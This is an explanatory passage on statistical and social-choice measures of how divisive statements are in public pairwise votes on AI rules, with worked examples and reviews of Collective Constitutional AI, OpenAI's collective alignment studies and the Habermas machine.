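Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 84%, and −1 gives about 16%.

The votes alone can't determine 376,000 numbers, so the model also assumes that people's opinions of each statement follow a bell curve:

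θ(p, i) ~ Normal(μᵢ, 1)

Here μᵢ is the statement's average appeal, which the model estimates, and 1 is the spread, which Salganik and Levy fixed in advance. A computer then searches for values that fit the votes and the assumptions. It does this by producing many plausible versions of the matrix, which took about 36 hours for each survey. The score of a statement is the average chance that it wins, over all people and all rivals:

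score of i = 100 × average of Φ(θ(p, i) − θ(p, j))

This score can't show how divisive a statement is, because it is an average and the model gives every statement the same spread. When people haven't voted on a statement, the model fills in their values from the bell curve, so a ban and a yearly report would seem to divide those people equally, however other people voted.

The change needed is small. The organiser gives each statement its own spread and estimates it from the votes:

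θ(p, i) ~ Normal(μᵢ, σᵢ)

The spread σᵢ is then the measure of divisiveness. To see what the numbers mean, take a statement with average appeal and compare it with an equally appealing rival about which everyone feels the same. Its win rate is 50 whatever the spread:

| Spread σᵢ | How often the middle two thirds of people choose the statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time |
| 0.5 | 31% to 69% |
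| 1 | 16% to 84% |
| 2 | 2% to 98% |

Fixing the value at 1 therefore means assuming quite a lot of disagreement about every statement. Lauderdale and Blumenau also assume an equal spread for every problem. This matters less in their study because they compare group averages and don't use the spread to measure division. But they note that their estimates of those averages depend on the assumed spread.

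A model with separate spreads still needs several votes on the same statement from each person. If people vote only once, the computer will still return a value for σᵢ, but it will base it on how the statement's win rate differs between weak and strong rivals. Suppose one rival is less appealing than the statement by 1, another is more appealing by 1, and people agree about both rivals. If people also agree about the statement, it wins 84% of its votes against the weak rival and 16% against the strong one. If its spread is 2, it wins 67% and 33%, because some people like it enough to choose it over the strong rival and others dislike it enough to choose the weak one.

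The figures would be just as flat if the statement were confusing and people partly guessed. Telling these cases apart requires repeated votes.

### How pooling hides division when votes are few

When someone has cast only a few votes on a statement, the model estimates their view partly from everybody else's votes. This is called pooling, and it usually makes the estimate for each person more accurate. But it also pulls the estimates towards the average, which makes the public look more united.

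The mild camps from an earlier example show how strong the pull is. Half the people choose statement S 75% of the time and the other half choose it 25% of the time. A simple form of pooling gives a person's own v votes on S a weight of

v / (v + 3)

and gives the overall average the rest. (The 3 depends on how much people differ; if they differed more, it would be smaller.) Someone who chose S every time would get these estimates:

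| Votes on S | Weight of own votes | Estimated rate for someone who always chose S | Apparent spread of rates (true spread 25 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 63% | 13 points |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 16 points |
| 8 | 73% | 86% | 21 points |

If people voted on S only once each, taking the best estimate for each person and calculating the spread across people gives only half the real spread. A statement added late would then look less divisive than it is, whereas the uncorrected vote-based score would make it look more divisive.

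The solution is to report σᵢ itself, or to calculate the spread in each plausible matrix that the computer produces and average the results. These matrices include the uncertainty about individuals, so they don't pull everybody's estimates towards the middle.

The spreads need some pooling too, because a handful of repeated votes can make σᵢ far too high or too low. If a statement's own votes suggest a spread of 2, the typical spread is 1, and the model weights both equally, the estimate will be about 1.5. Statements with little data end up near the typical spread even if they aren't moderately divisive, so the organiser should publish a margin of error with each spread and mark the statements whose margin is too wide to show how divisive they are.

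The bell curve is also a limitation, because a large σᵢ can come from two opposing camps or from opinions scattered over a wide range, and the model treats these alike. Adding information about the voters, such as their party, helps. If the organiser gives each party its own average for every statement, the difference between the averages measures the division between parties, and σᵢ measures the division within them. If σᵢ for a ban on powerful models falls from 2 to 0.5 when party is added, party accounts for most of the disagreement. If σᵢ stays near 2, people in the same party disagree with each other about the ban, and the organiser has to look for another explanation, such as whether AI threatens their jobs.

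## Choosing among measures of divisiveness

The vote-based score and the spread in a statistical model both measure how much people differ over a statement, but they can rank different statements as most divisive. This can happen even when everyone has ranked every statement without mistakes, because measures of divisiveness give different weight to how many people are on each side and how far apart the sides are.

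### Ten people and six rules

Colley and colleagues show this with ten people who rank six issues. With AI rules in place of their letters, the rankings are:

- **One person:** companies decide, approval, labels, yearly report, open code, accident reports.
- **Four people:** accident reports, approval, labels, yearly report, open code, companies decide.
- **Five people:** accident reports, open code, labels, yearly report, approval, companies decide.

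("Approval" means that a government agency approves powerful models before release, and "open code" means that companies publish their models' code.)

| Rule | Places | Win rate | Score ignoring group size | Score weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 1st for nine people, 6th for one | 90 | 100 | 36 |
| Companies decide | 6th for nine people, 1st for one | 10 | 100 | 36 |
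| Approval | 2nd for five people, 5th for five | 50 | 49 | 41 |
| Open code | 2nd for five people, 5th for five | 50 | 49 | 41 |
| Labels | 3rd for everyone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly report | 4th for everyone | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The vote-based score from the previous section ignores group size. It gives accident reports the maximum because one person places them last and everybody else places them first. The weighted score ranks approval and open code highest because they split the ten people evenly.

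To calculate the weighted score, the organiser multiplies each difference between the two sides by a weight before averaging. For a comparison between statements i and j, the weight is

(4 × share who chose i × share who chose j)^α

The organiser sets α anywhere from 0 to 1. The higher it is, the less a small group counts:

| Split on the pair | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
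| 75–25 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 90–10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 95–5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 99–1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Navarrete and colleagues used the version with α = 0. With α = 1, the score is close to a standard measure of polarisation in economics. At α = 0.5, accident reports still lead approval by 60 to 44, and approval overtakes them only when α passes about 0.86, so the middle setting isn't a neutral compromise.

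Setting α is a political choice. Suppose a rule would make AI companies check every user's face, and 5% of people can't pass such a check. A drafter who wants to hear their objection should use α = 0, while one who wants to know which disputes could split a parliament evenly should use α = 1. It seems best to publish both lists, or at least to fix α before voting starts, so that nobody can choose the value that gives a convenient answer.

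A low α doesn't help if too few members of the minority vote on a pair. The 40-vote design described earlier gives each pair about 83 votes, so a 5% minority would have about four voters, far below the suggested minimum of 20. The organiser can show the pair to all 1,000 participants, which would raise that to about 50, or recruit extra members of the minority.

Colley and colleagues also give a quick way to find the two groups that differ most over a statement. The organiser sorts people by where they place the statement and tries every way of splitting that order in two. The best split is five people against five for the statement on approval, and one against nine for the statement on accident reports.

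### The variance of a statement's rank

Rank variance measures how widely a statement's place varies from person to person. The organiser finds the statement's average place, squares each person's distance from it, and averages the squares. Accident reports have an average place of 1.5. Nine people are half a place away and one is 4.5 places away, so the variance is (9 × 0.25 + 20.25) / 10 = 2.25. Approval has an average place of 3.5 and everyone is 1.5 places away, which also gives 2.25.

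Rank variance can't separate the four disputed rules in this example. If the group grew to 20 people and still had only one dissenter on accident reports, the variance for that rule would fall to about 1.2. The variance for approval would stay at 2.25 if the new members also split evenly.

The weighted score with α = 1 is nearly the same measure as the rank variance. If the organiser keeps the sign of each difference instead of ignoring it, the score always equals the rank variance multiplied by 4 / (number of statements − 1)². For accident reports, this gives 2.25 × 4/25 = 0.36, shown as 36 in the table. Approval gets 41 instead of 36 only because one of its five differences is reversed. The nine people who prefer approval to letting companies decide rank approval lower, on average, than the one person who doesn't.

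Rank variance and the divisiveness score are less closely correlated when α = 0. In simulations by Colley and colleagues, the correlation between rank variance and this unweighted score was high with a few issues but dropped to around 0.5 with more.

### Adding people who hold every possible view

Endriss rejects rank variance because adding voters who together hold every possible ranking equally often can change which statement it rates as most divisive. As a group, these voters treat all statements alike, so they should only dilute the existing disagreement.

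Suppose two people rank three rules. Both put "no rules" last, but one puts tests before labels and the other puts labels before tests. Now add six people, one for each possible order:

| Measure | Tests | Labels | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank variance, two people | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rank variance, eight people | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Vote-based score (α = 0), two people | 25 | 25 | 0 |
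| Vote-based score (α = 0), eight people | 63 | 63 | 73 |

The original two people agreed completely about "no rules", yet it is now the most divisive statement. Endriss proves that rank variance can fail this way whenever there are three or more statements. As the table shows, the unweighted vote-based score fails the same test. So does the weighted one, which gives 69 to "no rules" and 61 to the others. Anyone who rejects rank variance for this reason should also doubt the vote-based scores.

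The requirement is open to question, though. Four of the eight people put "no rules" last and two put it first, while three people put tests first, three put them second and two put them last, and the counts for labels are the same. Someone who met only these eight people could reasonably call "no rules" the most contested. Divisiveness depends on who is in the group, and it isn't obvious that newcomers with evenly spread views should be an exception.

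The objection matters more when the newcomers have no views. Suppose a fifth of participants click at random, so they choose every statement half the time. If everyone else puts a statement last, its personal rates are 0% for four fifths of people and 50% for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 20 points. That is almost as large as the 25 points for the mild camps in the earlier example. If everyone else puts the statement in the middle, the standard deviation is close to 0. Careless voters can therefore make a statement look divisive when everyone else likes it or everyone else dislikes it. Before reporting that a statement near the top or bottom of the popularity ranking is divisive, the organiser should recalculate its score without the people who contradicted themselves on repeated pairs.

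### Publics that the usual measures confuse

Ouaguenouni and colleagues, writing in May 2026, compare four ways in which people might place one statement among 15. They suggest two further measures of the places people give it. Skewness shows whether the places bunch towards one end. Excess kurtosis is lowest, at −2, when half the people are at one point and half at another, and it rises when a few people are far from everyone else. (Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean place divided by the variance to the power 1.5. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance divided by the squared variance, minus 3.)

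| Where people place the statement | Rank variance | Vote-based score (α = 0) | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 15 places | 18.7 | 38 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Half first, half last | 49 | 100 | 0 | −2 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.3 | 100 | −4.1 | 15.1 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest 8th | 18.7 | 38 | 0 | −0.4 |

The vote-based score is the same for an even split and a 5% minority. Neither that score nor rank variance can distinguish a public scattered across all ranks from one with most people in the middle and a small group at each end. Excess kurtosis distinguishes all four cases.

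Excess kurtosis needs more data than rank variance or skewness. To calculate rank variance, the organiser needs two votes on the statement from the same person, each against a different rival statement. Skewness takes three such votes and excess kurtosis takes four. This fits the earlier finding that it takes at least four votes per person to tell two mild camps from a mostly undecided public.

In data from the 2017 French election, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon would both count as highly disputed candidates by rank variance, but they fall in different regions on the two further measures. The result covers only people who ranked all 22 candidates, and the researchers suspect that Le Pen's voters were underrepresented among them.

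Pairwise totals are enough in two special cases. In one, each statement has the same strength for everybody and people's rankings differ only by chance (the Plackett–Luce model), so there are no camps to find. In the other, people have real differences of opinion, but they all see the statements on the same line, and each person likes a statement less the further it is from their favorite. Suppose the line runs from strict to mild, with a ban, tests and no rules. Nobody then puts tests last. If 40% prefer the ban to tests and 25% prefer no rules to tests, 40% must have the ban as their favorite, 25% no rules and the remaining 35% tests. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that this works for any number of statements on such a line, so one vote per person would be enough. But the organiser has to know the line in advance, and views on AI rules may not follow one.

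*Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) offers another approach, which accepts incomplete rankings. Its polarisation indices describe a whole electorate, so a drafter can't use them to choose which statement to discuss.

### What a measure should do

Instead of comparing formulas on examples, Endriss lists requirements that a good measure might meet and asks which of them are compatible. A measure here is any rule that takes everybody's complete ranking and names one or more statements as the most divisive. Besides the requirement about adding every possible ranking, the main ones are:

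- **Equal treatment.** It makes no difference which person holds which ranking, or what the statements are called.
- **Fixed place.** If everybody puts a statement in the same place, it isn't among the most divisive. (The exception is a vote in which all the rankings are identical, where every statement ties.)
- **Near-duplicates.** Two statements count as near-duplicates if they are next to each other in everybody's ranking. If one of them is among the most divisive together with some statement that isn't its near-duplicate, the other one has to be on the list too.
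- **Upside down.** Reversing everybody's ranking doesn't change the result.
- **No hopeless statements.** If everybody prefers some other statement to this one, it isn't among the most divisive.

Some natural measures fail the fixed-place requirement. One splits the voters into two groups in every possible way and counts how often a statement wins in one group but not in the other. Endriss gives an example with three people and five proposals. Each person has a different favorite, but all three rank proposal x second. Under the Borda count, x wins in every group of two, and the remaining person's favorite wins in the group of one. Proposal x therefore wins in exactly one group in every split and is rated the most divisive, although everyone ranks it second.

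### Do unpopular statements count?

The last two requirements on the list contradict each other. If a single person prefers a to b, the rule against hopeless statements allows only a. If that person's ranking is turned upside down, the same rule allows only b, but under the upside-down requirement the answer must be the same for both rankings.

For Endriss, whether to count unpopular statements depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to understand the public should count them. In the Brazilian vote, leaving them out would have hidden the dispute over privatisation. Someone who has to find a single rule worth debating may want to leave out statements that can't win.

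The formal version excludes very little in a real vote, because at least one person in 1,000 will usually prefer even an unpopular statement. A drafter who wants to leave out unpopular statements needs a threshold, such as a win rate of at least 50. In the ten-person example, accident reports and letting companies decide have the same rank variance and the same vote-based scores, with or without weighting. Only accident reports pass the threshold, and the drafter can ask the one opponent why they object. It is better to apply the threshold after calculating the scores on the full pool, since removing statements first would change the win rates of those that remain.

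### Three impossibility results

The first theorem shows that a measure can't both exclude hopeless statements and respect fixed places. Suppose half the people rank three statements a, b, c and the other half rank them a, c, b. Everybody ranks a first, so excluding hopeless statements rules out b and c, and respecting fixed places rules out a, which leaves no statement for the measure to select.

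This conflict arises partly because Endriss requires a measure to select at least one statement, whereas a drafter can accept the answer "none". Everyone's favorite is a, so if only one rule can go into the text, the disagreement over b and c doesn't matter.

The second theorem concerns measures based on the total disagreement in the vote. To test a statement, the organiser moves it to the top of everybody's ranking, which removes all disagreement about its place. If the total disagreement then falls a lot, the statement was divisive.

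Suppose half the people rank the statements a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. If the organiser moves any one statement to the top of every ranking, everybody agrees on that statement, and the two halves rank the remaining two in opposite orders. The total disagreement is the same whichever statement is moved, so the measure rates all three as equally divisive, even though everybody puts b in the middle. Endriss suggests that such measures fail to distinguish being divisive from making other statements look divisive, since having b between a and c puts them further apart in each ranking.

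The third theorem uses the same two rankings, abc and cba, to show that equal treatment, fixed places and the near-duplicate requirement can't all hold:

1. Everybody puts b in the middle, so the measure can't name b.
2. Swapping the names of a and c only swaps the two halves of the population. Equal treatment therefore means naming both a and c or neither.
3. The measure has to name something, so it names a and c.
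4. In both rankings, b is next to a, so they count as near-duplicates. The statements a and c don't, because b is between them.
5. The measure has named a together with c, so it must also name a's near-duplicate b, which step 1 rules out.

With these rankings, approval before release and the yearly report counted as clones in the earlier example, even though they are different rules. The near-duplicate requirement therefore seems the best one to give up for drafting, since the organiser can remove real rewordings before the vote.

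### What the theorems leave open

Endriss warns against treating any of the requirements as absolute, and doesn't conclude that measuring divisiveness is futile. The theorems show that every measure breaks at least one of the conflicting requirements on some set of rankings, but not how often this happens in real votes or how much harm it does. Endriss suggests looking for a weaker version of the near-duplicate requirement and calls for more research. The conference version, *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness under Ranked Preferences* (2026), is in the proceedings of a November 2026 meeting on algorithmic decision theory.

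The proofs also assume that everybody ranks all the statements without ties. Public votes on AI rules are far sparser, and Endriss leaves incomplete preferences to later work. The conflicts remain when votes are sparse, because a measure for sparse votes should also work when people answer every pair. But for most organisers, too few votes per person is a bigger problem than any of the three theorems.

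The scoring system can also change which proposals count as most divisive. In one of Endriss's examples, four people rank four proposals, and a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last place 0. All four proposals are then equally divisive. If a last place earns a tiny fraction of a point instead, the winner stays the same, but only two proposals remain the most divisive. A good argument for using win rates to measure popularity therefore doesn't automatically justify using them to measure division.

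### Looking for the most conflicting pair

A drafter who plans to write two alternative clauses needs two opposing statements, but the two statements that score highest for divisiveness may concern unrelated disputes. *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates* (Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) scores pairs directly. It looks for two statements that split people into large, preferably equal groups and that each person ranks far apart. The distance matters because two versions of a labelling rule could split people 50–50 without anyone caring much which one wins.

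For each pair, the organiser counts how many places apart each person puts the two statements and adds up the distances on each side. Accident reports are five places above letting companies decide for nine people, a total of 45, and five places below for one person, a total of 5. Approval and open code are three places apart for everybody, with a total of 15 on each side. Three of the proposed rules combine the totals differently:

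| Rule | Score of a pair | Accident reports and companies decide | Approval and open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSum | Each side's total × number of people on the other side, added together | 90 | 150 |
| MaxNash | One side's total × the other side's total | 225 | 225 |
| MaxSwap | The smaller total | 5 | 15 |

MaxSum and MaxSwap choose approval and open code, while MaxNash produces a tie. A fourth rule, MaxPolar, has a setting, p, much like α. It multiplies the evenness of the split by the average distance raised to the power p. With p above about 3, it would choose accident reports and letting companies decide.

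The rules also gave different results on real data. Delemazure and colleagues applied them to an online poll in which 5,755 people ranked all 11 candidates in the 2017 French presidential election. MaxSwap chose a far-left and a far-right candidate. MaxNash, which gives more weight to distance, chose the Socialist and a far-right candidate. The Borda count, which favors popular candidates, chose a left-wing candidate and a liberal.

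Pair rules have their own impossibility result. No sensible rule can always keep its chosen pair when people come to disagree more strongly over it. Suppose one person ranks four statements a, b, c, d, another ranks them b, a, d, c, and the rule chooses a and b. The second person then moves a to the bottom, making the ranking b, d, c, a. This increases the conflict between a and b, but the two people now also disagree about a and d. The first person places a and d three places apart and the second places them two apart, compared with one and three for a and b. A sensible rule has to switch to a and d. A drafter who repeats the vote after a debate shouldn't assume that a dispute has eased just because another pair has replaced it.

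An organiser with only pairwise votes doesn't know these distances, but can estimate them within a block. If someone votes on every pair among nine statements, the number of wins for each statement gives its approximate place in that person's ranking. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that totals for pairs and groups of three are enough to calculate all four rules, so the rules need no more detailed data than the vote-based score.

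### Which measure for which purpose

| What the drafter wants to know | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules divide known groups, such as parties | Gap in win rate between the groups | Misses divisions within each group |
| Whether a small minority strongly objects to a rule | Vote-based score with α = 0 | Needs enough members of the minority on each pair |
| Which rules split the public into large groups | Vote-based score with α = 1, or rank variance | Careless voters can raise the scores of very popular and very unpopular rules |
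| Whether people form two camps or have scattered views | Skewness and excess kurtosis | Needs at least four votes on the rule from each person |
| Which contested rule could still go into the text | Any of these scores, then a minimum win rate | "None" has to be a possible answer |
| Which two rules to write out as alternative clauses | MaxSwap for evenly matched sides, MaxNash for rules that people place far apart | Needs an estimate of how far apart each person places the two |

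## Confirming the divisions and using them to draft rules

The calculations give an organiser a shortlist of perhaps five statements that seem to divide the public. Before anyone drafts a rule about them, the organiser needs to know whether each division is real and what people disagree about. For example, suppose 1,000 people have voted on a pool of 30 statements, and "AI companies scan private chats for plans of violence" is among the five most divisive.

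### Rechecking the votes already collected

The easiest check is to split the participants at random into two halves, keeping each person's votes together, and list the five most divisive statements in each half. If the scores for the 30 statements were just noise, the two lists would share about 0.8 statements on average (5 × 5 / 30), and they would share four or more in fewer than one split out of 1,000. Repeating the split 100 times shows how often each statement makes the top five.

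Splitting the data also helps correct exaggerated scores. A statement near the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck, so its score is probably too high. The organiser can choose the shortlist from one half of the data and measure the scores in the other, which isn't affected by the first half's luck. If a gap of 24 points in the first half falls to 17 in the second, 17 is the figure to publish.

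The two halves can give the same wrong result because their participants were recruited the same way and saw the same wording. If hardly any non-graduates took part, neither half will reflect their views. A statement that each person voted on only a few times will also look too divisive in both halves, unless the organiser has corrected the score for that.

Next, the organiser removes any remaining near-duplicates, recalculates the ranking, and tries a second measure, such as the score weighted by group size. If the scanning statement drops after three similar statements about privacy are removed, its rank depended on them. A statement that ranks high only on the unweighted score may still matter to a small minority, so the organiser should keep it and note which measure it ranked high on.

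### Asking fresh participants

None of these checks can show what people meant by their votes. To find that out, the organiser has to ask new questions, preferably of people who didn't take part in the first vote.

In an earlier OpenAI study, people wrote and rated criteria for how a chatbot should answer sensitive questions. To test these criteria, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used them to score new answers and asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank the answers. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the criteria predicted new people's preferences, though only modestly. Large differences in score predicted preferences much better than small ones, which predicted little, so an organiser should expect the biggest divisions to hold up best when retested.

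For the scanning statement, 600 fresh participants could each do three things:

1. Vote on four pairs that set the statement against different rivals, chosen because it won about half its votes against each of them.
2. Say whether they agree with the statement, disagree or are unsure.
3. Write a sentence explaining why.

The four votes show whether people are still split. If everyone chose at random, 12.5% of participants would pick the statement either all four times or never. If there were two mild camps, one picking it 75% of the time and the other 25%, that share would be 32%. With two firm camps, it would be 100%. The second question separates whether people prioritize the statement from whether they accept it, and the third shows what they think the words mean.

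| Pairwise votes | Agree or disagree | Reasons | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still split | Many on each side | Contradict each other | Real conflict over the rule |
| Still split | Most people agree | Other things are more urgent | Different priorities |
| Still split | Many on each side | Describe different things | Different readings of the words |
| No longer split | Most people answer alike | No clear pattern | Chance in the first vote |

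Adding one or two statements that didn't look divisive the first time is a useful check. If fresh participants split over those as much as over the shortlisted statements, the shortlisted ones aren't especially divisive.

Real results will often be a mixture. Suppose a pilot with 50 people shows that many opponents of scanning imagine employees reading everyone's chats, while supporters imagine software that looks for threats. The organiser writes a clearer version, "Software checks private chats for plans of violence, and staff read only the chats it flags", and shows it to a random half of the 600.

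| Wording | Agree | Disagree | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Clearer | 57% | 33% | 10% |

With 300 people per wording, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 points, so the 12-point rise in agreement is probably real. Part of the original split came from people reading the statement differently. But a third of people reject even the clearer version. They write that nobody should search private conversations without a reason to suspect someone, and better wording won't remove that disagreement.

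A person should read the reasons, even if a language model sorts them first. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes two ways of turning participants' reasons into proposed rules, one led by a researcher and one automated. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Reading 600 one-sentence reasons at 15 seconds each takes two and a half hours.

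### What to do with a confirmed division

The drafter now knows that 57% accept scanning by software and 33% don't. There are at least five ways to continue.

The drafter can write competing versions. Version A would let software check every chat and require companies to report serious threats to the police. Version B would let companies search a user's chats only with a court order. Each side gets a text that it recognises as its own, and a parliament or a company's board can see what it is choosing between. Precise wording may also narrow the dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes how the company writes its rules for model behavior, reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely. That report draws on the experience of colleagues in one company, who probably disagree less than the public does. The drawback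 of competing versions is that they leave the dispute unsettled, and having two can make people overlook a possible third.

A trade is possible if each side cares most about a different rule. Suppose opponents of scanning also want to stop companies from using chats for advertising, while supporters worry that such a ban would make chatbots more expensive. To learn which way people lean on each rule and how strongly, an organiser could have them rate it from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), as Hitzig and colleagues did with criteria.

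| Rule | Supporters of scanning | Opponents of scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Software scans chats | +8 | −3 |
| No advertising based on chats | −2 | +9 |
| Both rules together | +6 | +6 |

Both sides prefer the package to having neither rule. If opponents rated scanning at −10, the package would leave them at −1, so there would be no deal. Some individuals also lose from the package, which these averages don't show, and nobody who answered the survey authorised the drafter to bargain for them. If people learn that extreme ratings win concessions, more of them will answer −10. If scanning violates a right to privacy, a ban on advertising doesn't make up for it.

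Deliberation is most useful when people's reasons depend on facts they could learn. Imagine a service with 100 million chats a day, of which 100 contain a real plan of violence. Software that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 90 real plans and flag about 100,000 innocent chats. Some supporters might change their minds on hearing this, and some opponents might if the software were much more accurate. An assembly of 50 people could question police officers, engineers and privacy lawyers about it. But an assembly takes months and costs money, and its members may end up with views that the rest of the public, who heard none of the evidence, doesn't share.

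Some rules can let users decide. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains hard rules that users can't override and defaults that they can. For instance, a model normally avoids insults but will "roast" a user who asks for it. If the public is split over tone or style, a default that users can change may be enough. Scanning can't be left to each user in this way, because anyone planning violence would switch it off, but a drafter could still let parents turn it on for their children's accounts. Someone also has to choose the setting for people who never change it, and OpenAI acknowledges that defaults are powerful.

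Finally, the drafter can leave scanning out and write only the rules that most people accept. This protects the rest of the text from a fight over one clause, and it is reasonable if another law already covers scanning. Otherwise, each company will decide whether to scan, so leaving out the rule has much the same effect as adopting Version C ("Companies may do as they like").

### Collective Constitutional AI

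Collective Constitutional AI, the fullest example of rules drafted from public votes, mostly took this last approach. It used agree-or-disagree votes on Polis, rather than pairwise votes, to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page lists it among several public exercises in 2023, along with projects for Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons.

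Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. They thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, but with it the study could not detect disagreement between people who follow AI and people who don't.

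Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements, most of which the moderators removed. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, the larger with about two thirds of the people. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's common-ground score, which is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, and took them from the top until they had 95 separate ideas. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution so that training would be as likely to work. The lowest score on the list was 0.723.

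To meet this standard, a statement that both groups like equally needs about 85% agreement in each. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller scores 0.54 and is excluded, although almost 80% of all participants agree with it. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short. The cut-off was based on the length of another document, and a longer constitution would have included more contested statements.

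The statements that the scoring method excluded for lack of consensus included two opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both as seed statements and marked them as potentially controversial, so they found this division because they already suspected it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left tradeoffs between conflicting principles to the model and that such choices need much more human input.

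They also measured how evenly people split on each statement:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

A score of 0 means unanimity, and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, the score for a statement with 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI development might transcend partisan divides, but they chose not to compare demographic groups, partly to protect privacy. Many of the statements were also hard to reject, such as one that AI should be kind, so the low median may reflect which statements were in the pool more than how much the public agrees.

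The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
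| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating by people) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters found a small difference in harm, but the paper calls the scale both "harmlessness" and "harmfulness", so it isn't clear which model did better. The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's answers were, probably because the public model refused to answer more often.

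These results show that a constitution from the public didn't make the model less capable, but not that the model followed it, because Huang and colleagues had no direct test of that. Some individual answers give evidence that it did, and one also reveals a weakness of drafting by consensus. One principle in the public constitution was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model wrote one. People can agree that AI shouldn't be scary and still want a ghost story when they ask for it. A drafter can catch this kind of problem by testing each principle on a few cases before adopting it.

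### What followed at OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of public opinion with its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

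The average of 80% doesn't show how divided people were. It could mean that everyone agreed with the Model Spec on four comparisons out of five, or that 60% of people always agreed with it and the other 40% agreed only half the time. The figure also depends on the language model that did the ranking, which was trained on human preference data and may have favoured popular answers.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement to future research. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. Its reviewers considered risks that participants judging single answers had little reason to think about, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. A second round of questions, like the one for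 the scanning rule, would have tested that.

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the participants' criteria. The full version has about 15 criteria per request, including some that conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and for this question it includes neither of those two.

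The researchers compared both versions with the crowd's average ranking of new answers. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order and the short one 76%, so removing the conflicts did not reduce agreement with the average ranking. But because the test uses an average, it can't show what a minority lost. The researchers say the short version often reflects the dominant views. For split questions, they recommend showing which criteria cause the disagreement and reporting results for different subgroups or weightings, rather than a single ranking. An organiser who drafts rules from a vote could similarly publish the contested statements next to the draft.

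### The Habermas machine

Another approach is to have a language model write a text that both sides might accept. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe how it works:

1. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question.
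2. A language model uses these to write 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a voting method called the Schulze rule selects one.
4. The system repeats this until it has four statements. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule selects the winner.

In a test with a citizens' assembly, members' views moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues also found that minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements.

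Chooi and colleagues object that this influence is only an average, and that the Schulze rule doesn't guarantee it. If a slight majority prefers one statement to every other, that statement wins, however much everyone else dislikes it. For example, if 100 people rank ten versions of the scanning rule, and 55 put "scan every chat and tell the police" first while 45 put it last, the Schulze rule selects it.

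They propose giving groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 45% of the people can block a version if all its members prefer more than 55% of the versions to it. Here the 45 opponents prefer nine of the ten versions to scanning every chat, so they can block it. The 55 supporters can also block "no scanning at all" if they all rank it last. The winner then has to be something in between, such as scanning only after another user reports a threat.

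To find such a version, the organiser asks a randomly chosen person to strike out the version they like least, then repeats this with other people until one version is left. This also works with pairwise votes, because a person can find their least favorite of 20 versions in 19 votes by always comparing the loser with the next version. Reducing 20 versions to one takes 19 people and 190 votes in total.

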